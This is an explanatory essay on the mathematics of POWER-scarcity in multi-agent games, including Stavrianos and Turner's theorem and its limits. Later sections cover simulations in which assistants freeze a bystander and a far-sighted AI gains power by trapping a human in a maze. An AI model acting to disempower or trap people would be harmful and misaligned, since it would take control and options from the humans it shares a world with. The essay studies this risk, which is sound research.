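The proof uses a Bayesian game, a model that the economist John Harsanyi developed in the late 1960s for situations in which people lack information about one another. At the start, each player draws a type, which here stands for its goal. Everyone knows how likely each combination of goals is, but each player sees only its own goal. The players then choose their actions without seeing one another's choices, and the game ends. Player i receives a reward rᵢ(tᵢ, a), which depends on its own goal tᵢ and on the list a of every player's action.

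A strategy is a rule that picks an action for each goal a player might have. It may also assign probabilities to actions, such as "if the goal is gold, go left 70 percent of the time". We write σ for all players' strategies together, and σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i.

Before acting, player i doesn't know the others' goals or how their random choices will turn out. It can average over both, using what its own goal suggests about theirs. The result, written fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ), is the reward it can expect from action aᵢ. POWER is then

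POWER(i, σ) = E[max fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

where the maximum is over the player's actions and E is the average over its possible goals. To calculate it, one holds the other players' strategies fixed, finds the player's best action for each goal and averages the results. The player's own strategy does not appear in the formula, so a player's POWER doesn't depend on how well it plays. There is no discount factor either, because the players act only once. The authors planned to extend the definition to games with many steps.

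In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards add up to the same number c for every combination of goals and actions. If c is zero, it is a zero-sum game. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* describes constant-sum games as maximally misaligned, since nothing the players do can make the group better off. Because the total is fixed, a change in one player's goal can affect rewards only if another player's goal changes too. If only one player's goal changed, the others' rewards for any given list of actions would stay the same, so that player's reward would have to stay the same as well.

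For example, suppose two miners, Ana and Ben, compete for a prize worth 1. On half of all days both want the gold seam, and on the other half both want the silver seam. Each picks a seam without seeing the other's choice. If they pick the same seam, they share the prize equally; otherwise, whoever is at the seam they both want gets the whole prize. When both go to the seam they want, each gets 1/2 and neither could do better, so each has a POWER of 1/2.

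Now suppose Ben goes to the gold seam every day out of habit. On silver days, Ana can have the silver seam to herself and win the whole prize, so her POWER is the average of 1/2 and 1, or 3/4. Ben's POWER is still 1/2, because Ana still follows her goals and he could get half the prize every day by following his. Their combined POWER has risen from 1 to 5/4, although the prize is still worth 1.

### The theorem and its proof

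The theorem applies to every constant-sum Bayesian game. If the payoffs total c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c if and only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Here, that means each player responds as well as possible to the others for every goal it might have. Every finite game has such an equilibrium, so the total POWER in a finite game can be as low as c.

The five-line proof compares what each player could get with what it actually gets. The symbol Σ means the sum over all players.

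1. Σ POWER(i, σ) = Σ E[max fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]. This is the definition, applied to each player in turn.
2. This is at least Σ E[fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)], where player i's own strategy now chooses aᵢ. The best action has given way to whatever the player actually does. An average of several numbers can't be larger than the largest of them, so each player's term either stays the same or falls.
3. That sum equals Σ E[rᵢ(tᵢ, a)]. The average now covers everyone's goals and everyone's actions, so each term is the reward the player can expect from the game as the players are actually playing it.
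4. That equals E[Σ rᵢ(tᵢ, a)], because adding up averages gives the same answer as averaging the sums.
5. That equals c, because the rewards add up to c every time.

The total can exceed c only because of the second line. For a single player, the two sides of that line are equal only if every action the player might take is among the best available for its goal, which means its strategy is a best response. The gap between the two sides is zero or positive for each player, so one player's gap can't cancel another's. The total is therefore c only when every player's strategy is a best response, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

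Turner did not believe this when Stavrianos first proposed it. He expected the players' POWER to add up to the same number however they played, because their rewards do. After rereading the essay, Shimi explained that this intuition confuses whether a player will win with what POWER measures, which is how well the player could do if everyone else kept playing the same way. Only one player can win, but several might each be able to win if they alone changed what they were doing.

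### Why missed opportunities count twice

A small rearrangement of the proof gives the exact size of the excess. Write uᵢ(σ) for the reward that player i can expect as things stand. These rewards add up to c, so

Σ POWER(i, σ) − c = Σ [POWER(i, σ) − uᵢ(σ)]

The excess is the sum of what each player loses by not playing a best response. When Ben always digs for gold, he gets 1/2 on gold days and nothing on silver days, an average of 1/4. He could have averaged 1/2, so he loses 1/4. Ana is already playing a best response, so she loses nothing. The excess is therefore 1/4, as expected.

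Stavrianos describes the lost reward as "double-counted". The quarter that Ben gives up counts toward Ana's POWER because she receives it, and toward Ben's because he could have had it. If nobody gives anything up, nothing is counted twice. In a later informal post, *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, Stavrianos notes that at a Nash equilibrium a player's POWER equals the reward it expects. He also argues for studying other situations, because equilibria describe perfect play, while real people make mistakes and some games have too many possible actions for anyone to examine.

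Researchers who train programs to play games already use the same quantity to measure how far the programs are from equilibrium. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software framework for this research, calls it NashConv and defines it as the sum of what each player would gain by switching to a best response. It defines exploitability in two-player constant-sum games as half of NashConv, so the players' total POWER in these games is c plus twice their exploitability. The theorem contains little new mathematics, since it restates a familiar measure of imperfect play as an amount of power.

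The proof uses the assumption that goals are opposed only in its last line, where the constant-sum condition fixes the players' total reward at c. In any game, total POWER equals the players' total expected reward plus the total they lose by not playing best responses. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes a measure of the players' combined incentive to switch strategies in games that need not be constant-sum. Like the total loss from not playing best responses, this measure is never negative and is zero only at an equilibrium. Without the constant-sum condition, better play could increase the total reward, and total POWER might go up.

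### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players called Even and Odd each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even wins a point if the coins match, and Odd wins it if they don't, so c = 1. The following calculation uses only Stavrianos and Turner's definition of POWER, but it does not appear in their essay. The players' goals are fixed in this game, so the calculation doesn't average over them.

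Suppose Even plays heads with probability p and Odd plays heads with probability q. If Even plays heads, it wins whenever Odd does too, which has probability q. If Even plays tails, it wins with probability 1 − q. Even's POWER is the larger of these, which equals 1/2 + |q − 1/2|. The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. By the same reasoning, Odd's best option wins with the larger of the probabilities p and 1 − p, so Odd's POWER is 1/2 + |p − 1/2|. Adding the two gives

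total POWER = 1 + |p − 1/2| + |q − 1/2|

| How they play | Even's POWER | Odd's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Even always plays heads, Odd mixes evenly | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Even plays heads 70% of the time, Odd 60% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Both mix evenly | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

When both players always play heads, Even wins every round. Odd loses every round but could win every round by switching to tails, so each player has a POWER of 1. When both choose heads or tails with equal probability, neither can gain by changing strategy, and this is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

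It is less obvious which player loses out when Even always plays heads and Odd mixes. Even is predictable, but as long as Odd keeps mixing, Even wins half the rounds whatever it plays. But Odd could win every round by always playing tails. In the proof, the loss is therefore Odd's, because Odd fails to exploit Even's predictability.

The same game shows why Turner's earlier definition would not have produced a result of this kind. Whatever Even plans to play, Odd's most hostile response is to choose each move with equal probability, which limits Even to 1/2. Even can limit Odd in the same way. Under that definition, each player would have a power of 1/2 in every row of the table, and the total would always be 1.

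Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter on *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, was troubled by the idea that players collectively have more power the worse they all play. To him, this sounded close to saying that everyone would be better off if everyone played badly, which can't be true in a zero-sum game. He suggested measuring "useful power" as a player's share of the total. Turner replied that this seemed misleading because it would make a changing quantity look constant. He thought ordinary intuitions about power were wrong here, because better play makes players less exploitable.

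This example supports Kokotajlo's concern about what a loss of POWER means. If the players go from always playing heads to mixing evenly, Odd's POWER falls from 1 to 1/2, but its expected winnings rise from 0 to 1/2. The POWER it lost was an opportunity it wasn't using. On Kokotajlo's measure, each player would have half the power before and after, so power would not appear to have become scarcer. POWER is a reasonable measure of how many openings the players leave one another, but a player with less of it is not necessarily worse off.

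### Two beginners at chess

The essay's example is chess. A player gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing, and a draw counts as a win for Black so that somebody always wins. The two players' rewards add up to zero. Chess fits the definition if a player's single action is a complete plan, with a move for every position that might arise.

When two beginners play chess, they can't both win, but each has the power to win, because the best possible play by either side would easily beat the moves the other is going to make. Each therefore has a POWER of about 1, for a total of about 2. If both players are perfect and draws count as wins for Black, one side must have a plan that wins against any defense. That side has a POWER of 1 and the other has a POWER of −1, for a total of zero. Scarce power can be split unevenly, as in this chess game, or evenly, as between perfect players in matching pennies.

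The beginners have this power only in a loose sense, because neither can find the winning plan. Two weak players can have so much POWER between them because the multi-agent definition counts every available action, including those a player would never think of. The adapted single-agent measure counts only the policies an agent knows about.

### From the theorem to the timing claim

The authors' inference that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter depends on smarter agents missing fewer opportunities and getting closer to an equilibrium as a result. The excess would then shrink, and total POWER would fall toward c. But a player who seizes one opportunity may give a rival a bigger one. Reaching the minimum could also take a lot of skill. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* notes that a computer can find an equilibrium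 efficiently in a two-player zero-sum game, but that the problem is much harder with more players.

Stavrianos admits that it seems odd at first for the players' collective POWER to fall as they improve. He explains that when one player's strategy improves, the others can no longer exploit its mistakes, though he adds that the effect probably needs more work. In the comments, he says more precisely that improving your actions reduces your opponents' POWER but doesn't affect your own. For instance, if Even switches from always playing heads to choosing heads or tails with equal probability, Odd's POWER drops from 1 to 1/2. Even's POWER doesn't change, because it depends only on Odd's strategy.

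Shimi at first found the result rather obvious, since playing better in a zero-sum game leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner agreed that the conclusion was intuitive, but he was excited that he could prove it with a notion of power that mirrors the one in his single-agent theorems. This is a fair reason to value the result, because the conjecture requires that the power agents seek be the same kind of thing as the power others lose.

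POWER is scarce in the sense that its total is the same at every equilibrium, so if one player has more in one equilibrium than in another, the other players together have less. For example, a judge might award a prize worth 1 to one of two contestants and get nothing either way. The contestants have no moves to make, and the judge has no reason to prefer either of them, so any choice is an equilibrium. If the first contestant's chance of winning rises from 30 to 80 percent, its POWER rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and the other's falls from 0.7 to 0.2. Away from equilibrium, everyone's POWER can rise together, as it does when Even and Odd both go from mixing evenly to always playing heads.

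The authors do not explain why growing scarcity should match the timing claim, but the reasoning seems to be that unskilled agents leave one another so many openings that all of them can have a lot of power at once. As they improve, the openings disappear, until one agent can have more power only if another has less. Their June 2021 follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, describes power-scarcity in terms of behavior, as the idea that unaligned agents "will eventually compete for power" as they grow smarter and more capable.

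## What the scarcity result leaves unproved

Stavrianos and Turner proved that players with fully opposed goals have the least POWER between them when everyone plays a best response. Several more steps are needed to show that agents avoid fighting over resources until they become sufficiently advanced, and some of those steps fail even in games with two players and two moves.

### Beginners fight too

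In a constant-sum game, whatever one player gains, the others lose, however skilled the players are. Two children who have just learned how the chess pieces move will miss most of their chances, but each is still trying to beat the other. Total POWER is higher between beginners than between perfect players, but the beginners' interests conflict just as much.

The timing claim requires skilled players to start fighting over things that weaker players left alone, and the theorem doesn't establish that they do. If anything, players have more incentive to take from each other when POWER is more plentiful, because at least one of them is then missing a chance to do so. When POWER is scarcest, no player can gain by changing what it does.

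A constant-sum game also can't include a fight that destroys something of value. Suppose Ana and Ben, the miners who compete for a prize worth 1, could ruin a third of the ore by fighting over it. They would have 1 between them if they didn't fight and 2/3 if they did, so the game wouldn't be constant-sum. When the total is constant, no outcome is better for everyone than another, so the players have no shared reason to hold back. The timing claim is about agents that could fight but don't, and those agents may well be playing a game that isn't constant-sum.

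### Playing better can raise total POWER

Matching pennies is a counterexample to the authors' inference that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter. Even wins if the two coins match, and Odd wins if they don't. Total POWER is 1 + |p − 1/2| + |q − 1/2|, where p and q are the chances that Even and Odd play heads.

Suppose Even plays heads half the time and Odd plays heads 60 percent of the time, so their POWER totals 1.1. Even notices Odd's bias and switches to always playing heads, which raises its win rate from 50 to 60 percent. But Odd could now win every round by always playing tails. Odd's POWER rises from 0.5 to 1, Even's stays at 0.6, and the total rises to 1.6. If the players keep taking turns to make the best possible reply, the total rises again and then stays the same.

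| Change of strategy | Mover's chance of winning | Total POWER afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Even switches to always heads | 0.5 → 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Odd switches to always tails | 0.4 → 1 | 2 |
| Even switches to always tails | 0 → 1 | 2 |
| Odd switches to always heads | 0 → 1 | 2 |

Every switch helps the player who makes it, yet total POWER ends up at 2, the highest it can be in this game.

Researchers have met the same problem when training programs to play games. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measures exploitability by adding up what each player could get with a best response. If each player has only one goal, this is the same as total POWER. The paper discusses double oracle, a standard method that gives each player a small set of strategies and finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies. The method then adds to each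 player's set a best reply to the other's equilibrium strategy, and repeats until it finds no new replies.

In the example, each player starts with one strategy, and the best reply to it earns 1 point, so exploitability is 2. After one round of training, both players know that reply and always use it. But a third strategy, which neither has learned yet, earns even more against that reply, so exploitability rises to 4.

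Double oracle eventually reaches an equilibrium, but in the worst case it must first add every strategy in the game. In large games researchers stop it early, and McAleer and colleagues warn that the players may then be more exploitable than when they started. This matters in practice because methods built on double oracle have achieved state-of-the-art results in the video game StarCraft and the board game Stratego. McAleer and colleagues propose instead that each player use only the strategies it knows, but prepare for an opponent who can use any strategy in the game. Exploitability then never rises from one round to the next. In the example, it falls from 2 to 4/3.

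Whether total POWER falls therefore depends on how a player improves. A player that becomes harder to beat leaves its opponent with less POWER, but one that becomes better at beating its current opponent may leave that opponent with more.

The authors' inference would hold if "smarter" meant "closer to equilibrium", measured by how much the players lose by not playing best responses. That loss equals the excess POWER, so total POWER would have to fall as the players got smarter. But the claim would then only restate the theorem, and Even and Odd would count as less smart after Even learned to win more often.

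### One round and a fixed prize

Each player in the theorem acts once and cannot raise its own POWER, so the model contains no power-seeking in the conjecture's sense, where an agent first gains power and then uses it. In a game with many steps, a player could use its early moves to get into a stronger position, which is one reason the authors' planned extension matters.

Whether a game is constant-sum can also depend on when the rewards are counted. If the two robots that each claim one plot of land a day care only about how many plots they hold at the end of day 10, both can have 10. If they care instead about how many they hold once all 100 plots are taken, their rewards add up to 100, although the robots are no more skilled.

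Assuming a constant total also leaves out the discovery of new options. Pattern, a commenter on *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, asked whether power-scarcity holds in games that aren't constant-sum. Stavrianos replied that they had proved only limiting cases. Pattern then saw no theoretical reason for it to fail in games, but thought life might be different, because new ideas can open up options that nobody had before. In a game, by contrast, all the moves exist from the start.

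In the mining example, Ana and Ben's total POWER was 5/4 when Ben always dug for gold, and would fall to 1 if he learned to play well. But if his new skill also doubled the yield of both seams, the prize would be worth 2 and total POWER under perfect play would be 2, so the miners would have more POWER between them after becoming more capable.

The model also leaves out negotiation. Players who act only once, without seeing one another's choices, can't offer to divide a resource or respond to a threat.

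### When the players want the same thing

If matching pennies is changed so that both players earn 1 when the coins match and nothing when they don't, each player's best option still depends on the other's habits as before, and total POWER is still 1 + |p − 1/2| + |q − 1/2|. Players with opposed goals do best to mix evenly, which lowers the total to 1, but players with the same goal do best to settle on the same side of the coin, which raises it to 2. When they move from random play to coordination, each player's POWER doubles.

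Random play is also a Nash equilibrium here, because neither player can do better by changing strategy while the other chooses at random. Total POWER is therefore 1 in one equilibrium and 2 in another, which can't happen in a constant-sum game. Random play is also a counterexample to the authors' suspicion that players with identical rewards would have as much POWER in total as they could in the best case. The suspicion is correct if the players coordinate on the best outcome.

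Total POWER also doesn't always measure how well players with a shared goal are doing. In a game that rewards matching, if one player always plays heads and the other always tails, they earn nothing. But either could earn 1 by switching, so their total POWER is 2, the same as if they matched every time.

### Goals that are merely different

The conjecture is mostly about agents whose goals are unrelated to people's. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, isn't trying to make people worse off. In the comments, Stavrianos said his broader aim was a theory in which scarcity depends on how similar the players' goals are. He hoped it would give reason to expect that an AI with roughly unrelated goals would compete with people for power.

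The theorem doesn't cover the conjecture's case, in which an AI could have any of many goals while human goals stay the same. In a constant-sum game, the AI's and humans' rewards must always add up to the same total. That can't hold across all the AI's possible goals if its goal makes any difference to its rewards.

Suppose Ana and Ben no longer always want the same metal. Each morning, each is equally likely to want gold or silver, regardless of what the other wants. A miner gets 1 for having the seam they want to themselves, 1/2 for sharing it and nothing at the other seam. If both dig where they want to, each finds the other there half the time, so each has a POWER of 3/4 and the total is 3/2.

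If Ben goes back to always digging for gold, he is still in Ana's way half the time. Her POWER and his both stay at 3/4, so his bad habit leaves the total unchanged. If he oversleeps and never reaches the mine, Ana's POWER rises to 1 and the total to 7/4. So when goals are unrelated, the effect of bad play on the total depends on whether a player's mistakes keep them out of other people's way.

### The argument under the 2021 essay

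When Shimi called the theorem obvious, he was partly complaining that the authors had built little on it. He told Turner that he would accept a new definition without much explanation if it produced many results, but this one had produced so few that he needed a fuller account of why it mattered. After working through the proof again, he was "a bit more excited" about the definition. Turner's defense of the result concerned scarcity, so it doesn't support the claim about when agents fight.

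Kokotajlo proposed measuring each player's share of the total because he wanted a measure by which, if everyone became less competent, they wouldn't all become more "usefully" powerful. Shares have this property because one player's share can't grow unless another's shrinks.

But shares can also give odd results. When Even starts exploiting Odd's bias, it wins more often, yet its share of total POWER drops from about 55 percent to about 38 percent because Odd now has a bigger opportunity that it isn't using. In a zero-sum game at equilibrium, total POWER is zero, so shares are undefined. Turner replied that ordinary intuitions were at fault, but Kokotajlo wrote that it felt very different to him, and the discussion ended without agreement.

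Another commenter, Ericf, thought "power" was an odd word for the idea. Ericf wrote that in sociology it means something like how much a person can change their environment, whatever their reasons, while the essay used it for a kind of result. Turner replied that many philosophers use the word for an individual's ability to do a wide range of things. That usage fits his definition but not the essay's chess example, where the player's only goal is to win. With only one goal to average over, POWER is just the best result the player could expect.

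### Trying to measure how opposed goals are

In June 2021, Stavrianos and Turner returned to the cases between fully shared and fully opposed goals. In *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, they set out to define a number measuring how aligned the players in any game are, and then to relate that number to the scarcity of POWER.

They tried several measures on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, both players might earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects alone earns 3 and leaves the other with nothing. One measure was the players' total reward, which here rises by 1 for each player who cooperates. Another was covariance, which measures whether their rewards tend to rise and fall together. If both defect half the time, the covariance is −1, which suggests that their interests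 conflict. But the covariance is zero whenever both players' choices are certain, so a pair who always cooperate get the same score as a pair who always defect.

Their main proposal compares three totals:

players' current total reward ≤ largest total they could reach together ≤ sum of each player's best possible reward

They call these the Coordination-Alignment Inequalities. The gap between the first two totals is what the players lose by failing to coordinate. The gap between the last two is what they would still lose if they coordinated perfectly, because they can't all have their favorite outcome at once. The authors' measure of alignment, α, is the second total minus the third, so it is zero if one outcome is best for everyone and negative otherwise.

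| Game | Total reward at an equilibrium | Largest joint total | Sum of individual bests | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies (win 1, lose 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Both earn 1 if coins match | 2 if they coordinate | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Matching pennies and the Prisoner's Dilemma get the same score, although only in the Prisoner's Dilemma can both players gain by working together. The authors call this a coincidence of the reward sizes they chose. They also acknowledge that one implausible outcome with a huge reward, such as winning the lottery, could change α drastically. The measure doesn't account for what the players are likely to do.

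For the same reason, α doesn't determine how much POWER they have. If their goals are fixed, total POWER lies between the first and third totals, because a player can always get at least what it now expects, but never more than its best possible reward. In a constant-sum game, the first total is always c, which gives the theorem's lower bound. In other games, total POWER can be above or below the middle total, the most the players can earn together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that total is 4 and α is −2, but total POWER is 6 when both players cooperate, since each could earn 3 by defecting, and 2 when both defect.

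This example gives the timing claim some support outside constant-sum games. Two players who cooperate out of habit have a total POWER of 6, which falls to 2 once they become shrewd enough to see the advantage of defecting. But both players lose, with each one's POWER dropping from 3 to 1 and its reward from 2 to 1. If they became shrewder still and found a way to keep each other cooperating, their rewards would recover.

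As *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) explains, Kalai and Kalai observed in 2009 that every two-player game is, in exactly one way, the sum of a shared part, where both players get the same reward, and an opposed part, which is zero-sum. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shared part gives each player 2 if both cooperate, 1.5 if only one defects and 1 if both defect. When only one defects, the opposed part transfers 1.5 from the cooperator to the defector.

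A player's POWER in the whole game is not the sum of its POWER in the shared and opposed parts, because the player must choose one action for both. We therefore can't apply the scarcity theorem to the opposed part and then add the shared part back in. Against a defector, the best action in the shared part is to cooperate, which earns 1.5, and the best action in the opposed part is to defect, which earns 0. These sum to 1.5, but the player's POWER in the whole game is only 1.

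Stavrianos and Turner thought they had made substantial progress on defining alignment, but they had only suggested ways to relate it to POWER. They still didn't know which measure was right, how individual incentives relate to the good of the group, or where cooperation gives way to bargaining. Their last open question was how all of this connects back to POWER-scarcity.

### Later results for mixed goals

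Stavrianos had already proved one scarcity result that holds whatever the players' goals are. In *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, he defines a player's IMPACT as, roughly, how much its action shifts the expected value of some outcome. The variances of the players' IMPACTs can't add up to more than the variance of the outcome. For example, if four people each flip a fair coin and the outcome is the number of heads, the variance is 1 and each person accounts for a quarter of it.

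However, a player who always does the same thing has no IMPACT, even if it could change everything by doing something else. POWER measures what a player could do, so a limit on IMPACT doesn't limit POWER. Stavrianos conjectured that a bound on POWER would follow from his result, but he had no precise link between the two. He also described the work as essentially his own and unreviewed.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) proves bounds on how much welfare people can lose when they delegate decisions to agents in games with mixed goals. The bounds depend on how capable the agents are and how well the various goals fit together. One of the paper's lemmas shows that small mistakes can compound and sharply reduce individual payoffs when several agents interact. But welfare and POWER can differ, as they do for the two players who always choose opposite sides of the coin.

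Power can also be dangerous among agents that share a goal. Li and Dennis (2023) warn in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that training agents only to maximize their team's reward can concentrate power, so that one agent's failure or hostility could ruin the result for the whole team.

Two recent papers use empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions influence its future. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state and everyone else's actions as noise. Other agents therefore reduce an agent's influence even if their goals don't conflict with its own. Because the model assumes this interference from the start, it can't show how often other agents' actions help instead.

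Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, come closer to the situation in the conjecture. They study an AI assistant that helps a user while a bystander nearby pursues their own goals. Their theorem concerns actions that increase the user's empowerment and reduce the bystander's. If the trained assistant takes such actions often enough that the bystander's losses outweigh any gains from the assistant's other actions, the bystander ends up with less empowerment than they would have with a reference assistant, which in the experiments acts at random. This can happen even if the assistant isn't hostile and the total amount of empowerment isn't fixed. But the theorem assumes that the assistant keeps making these trade-offs, and leaves open the harder question of how often it would.

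To find out, Yang and colleagues trained assistants in small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. One group of assistants learned to maximize the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
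|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The rates near one half are hard to interpret because the formal definition counts any drop in empowerment, so chance variation alone could produce drops in about half the layouts. The contrast in the last row is much clearer. Assistants that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander repeatedly when it tried to move near the user. The researchers suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. Assistants that maximized the user's empowerment already modeled the bystander as moving at random, so they had less reason to stop it.

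Giving the assistant more abilities therefore made things much worse for the bystander under one objective but not the other. "Capability" here means what the assistant can physically do, not how well it plays. The experiment shows that an agent can take power from someone without wanting to harm them, but the bystander follows a fixed rule, so it can't learn to resist or start a fight over that power.

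## Simulated agents with unrelated goals and different planning horizons

Yang and colleagues changed what an assistant could physically do, but a test of the timing claim also needs agents that differ in how far ahead they plan. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) came closest to such a test. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and Simon Suo, who posts as simonsdsuo, simulated a human and an AI with unrelated goals in a small maze. They compared agents that care almost only about their next step with agents that plan far ahead. The post is part of a series, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, on whether AIs that learn faster than people will compete with them by default.

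In the maze, only a far-sighted AI gains from being able to trap the human in a dead end. This fits well with the claim that agents avoid fighting over resources until they become sufficiently advanced. However, the overall measure of conflict does not rise as the AI plans further ahead.

### A human who learns first

At each step, the human and the AI simultaneously stay put or move to a neighboring cell on a grid. A state consists of both agents' positions. Each agent's goal assigns a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state, so the human's reward depends on the AI's position as well as the human's own.

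The procedure has four steps.

1. The researchers draw a reward function for the human and another for the AI.
2. They work out the human's optimal policy while the AI moves at random. This stands for a human living in nature before anyone has built the AI.
3. They freeze the human's policy and work out the AI's optimal policy against it. The assumption is that an AI learns so much faster than a person that, to the AI, the person seems to stand still.
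4. They calculate how much reward each agent can expect from every state and average the results over many pairs of goals.

This gives the human and the AI each a POWER value in every state. The researchers then calculate the correlation between the two values across all states. A correlation of 1 means the two agents' POWER rises and falls together perfectly. A negative correlation means that one agent tends to have less POWER in states where the other has more.

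The AI's POWER follows the same idea as Stavrianos's definition for multiplayer games, because it is the best the AI can do against a fixed opponent. The human's POWER instead measures how well the human does by acting as it did before the AI arrived, so a human who adapted might do better. The researchers chose this definition because agents that adapted to each other would have to reach a Nash equilibrium, and a game can have several, with different amounts of POWER in each.

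They give the human's POWER as

POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V_H(s, γ) − R_A(s)]

where V_H is the human's expected total reward and R_A is the AI's reward in the current state. This appears to be a slip. Turner's formula subtracts the agent's own current reward. The human's total includes the human's current reward, R_H(s), so that is the term to remove, and the researchers do remove it in a technical appendix. The slip makes no difference to the exact values in these experiments. Both agents' rewards average 1/2 in every state, so subtracting either one gives the same result. If the slip were also in the code, it would only add noise to averages over a limited sample of goals.

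### Nine cells

The first two-agent experiment uses a 3×3 grid with 81 states. The agents can share a cell and pass through each other. When they always have the same reward function, the correlation between their POWERs is exactly 1. In this case, the human's POWER is 0.9139 when the human is in the center and the AI is in a corner, and rises slightly to 0.9206 when they swap positions. The AI pursues the same goal and has adapted to the human's behavior, so its freedom of movement is worth more to the human than the human's own.

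When the two goals are independent, the correlation is about −0.5. The human now has the most POWER when it is in the center and the AI is in a corner. Positions that help one agent tend to hurt the other even though their goals are unrelated, which Harris and Suo call "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

Other simulations gave the agents identical goals with some probability and independent goals otherwise. The correlation between their POWERs rises to zero when the goals are identical about one time in five. The exact figure depends on how the goals are mixed, since a different method could make the same overall similarity affect the correlation more or less.

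### Why the AI's freedom costs the human anything

Even though the agents can walk through each other, their interests conflict because of their rewards. A simplified case shows how.

Suppose both agents care only about the next step, and the human has two possible moves. If the AI has only one move, the human knows where the AI will be and can choose the better of two random rewards, for an expected reward of 2/3. If the AI has two moves, each of the human's moves can lead to either of two rewards, depending on what the AI does. The human learned its policy while the AI was moving at random, so it picks the move with the better average. Its expected reward falls to 37/60, or about 0.62. The AI knows the human's policy and can predict its move, so the AI's expected reward rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

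The second move therefore raises the AI's POWER. It also lowers the human's, but only by making the human's next reward harder to predict, not by taking anything from the human. An AI that still moved at random would lower the human's POWER by the same amount, since the AI's preferences are unrelated to the human's.

If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, the AI's position would make no difference to the human, and the correlation would be zero as long as the agents could share cells. The negative correlation on the 3×3 grid therefore depends on assuming that each agent cares where the other is. There is some reason to assume this, because people and AI systems would share one world, and what one does to it can matter to the other. But this is interference, which is quite different from a fight over land or energy.

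### The maze

The maze fits in a 7×7 square and has 31 open cells, so two agents that can share a cell have 31 × 31 = 961 possible states. The researchers compared discount factors of 0.1 and 0.99. At 0.1, the next step accounts for 90 percent of the weight in POWER and the next two steps for 99 percent. At 0.99, the next step accounts for 1 percent and the next 100 steps for about 63 percent.

Earlier runs with a single agent gave some reason to expect that planning further ahead would make conflict worse. A short-sighted agent in the maze has about the same POWER at every junction, because each offers several moves. A far-sighted agent has the most POWER near the middle of the maze, where no cell is very far away. As the planning horizon grew, high POWER became concentrated in fewer cells. The researchers thought this hinted at competition, since several agents might want the same few cells,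 but they drew no firm conclusion.

With two agents, the short-sighted human loses POWER when the AI has more moves available. In one pair of examples with the human in the same cell, its POWER is 0.680 when the AI is next to it in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI is at a junction. The one-step reasoning above gives almost the same values, about 0.67 and 0.65, if the human has four possible moves and the AI has three in the corridor and four at the junction. Most of the human's loss here seems to come from not knowing where the AI will go.

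The researchers then added a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell, which leaves 31 × 30 = 930 states. They repeated the comparison, with independent goals throughout.

| Correlation between the agents' POWERs | Short-sighted (0.1) | Far-sighted (0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the new rule makes the correlation less negative. An AI in the next cell now blocks one of the human's moves, which lowers the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640 in the corridor example. When the AI is farther away, at the junction, the human's POWER hardly changes, at 0.651. The human is therefore better off with the AI at the junction, which reverses the earlier order. The AI also has less POWER when the human is next to it, so both agents benefit from keeping apart. Harris and simonsdsuo describe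 them as collaborating to avoid each other, though that may be too strong a word for two agents that each want room to move.

### The dead end

For far-sighted agents, the same rule makes the correlation more negative. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner. When the human is inside it and the AI is two steps from being able to block the exit, the human's POWER is much lower than in nearby cells. The AI's POWER is highest in these states.

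Although the human and the AI have unrelated goals, trapping the human helps the AI, probably because the AI's reward again depends on both their positions. A human with nowhere to go is easier to keep in a place that suits the AI, whatever the AI wants.

A short-sighted AI gains almost nothing from blocking the human. It needs two steps to reach the blocking position, so the benefit comes only after the second step. At a discount factor of 0.1, everything after that step makes up only 1 percent of the total weight the AI places on rewards.

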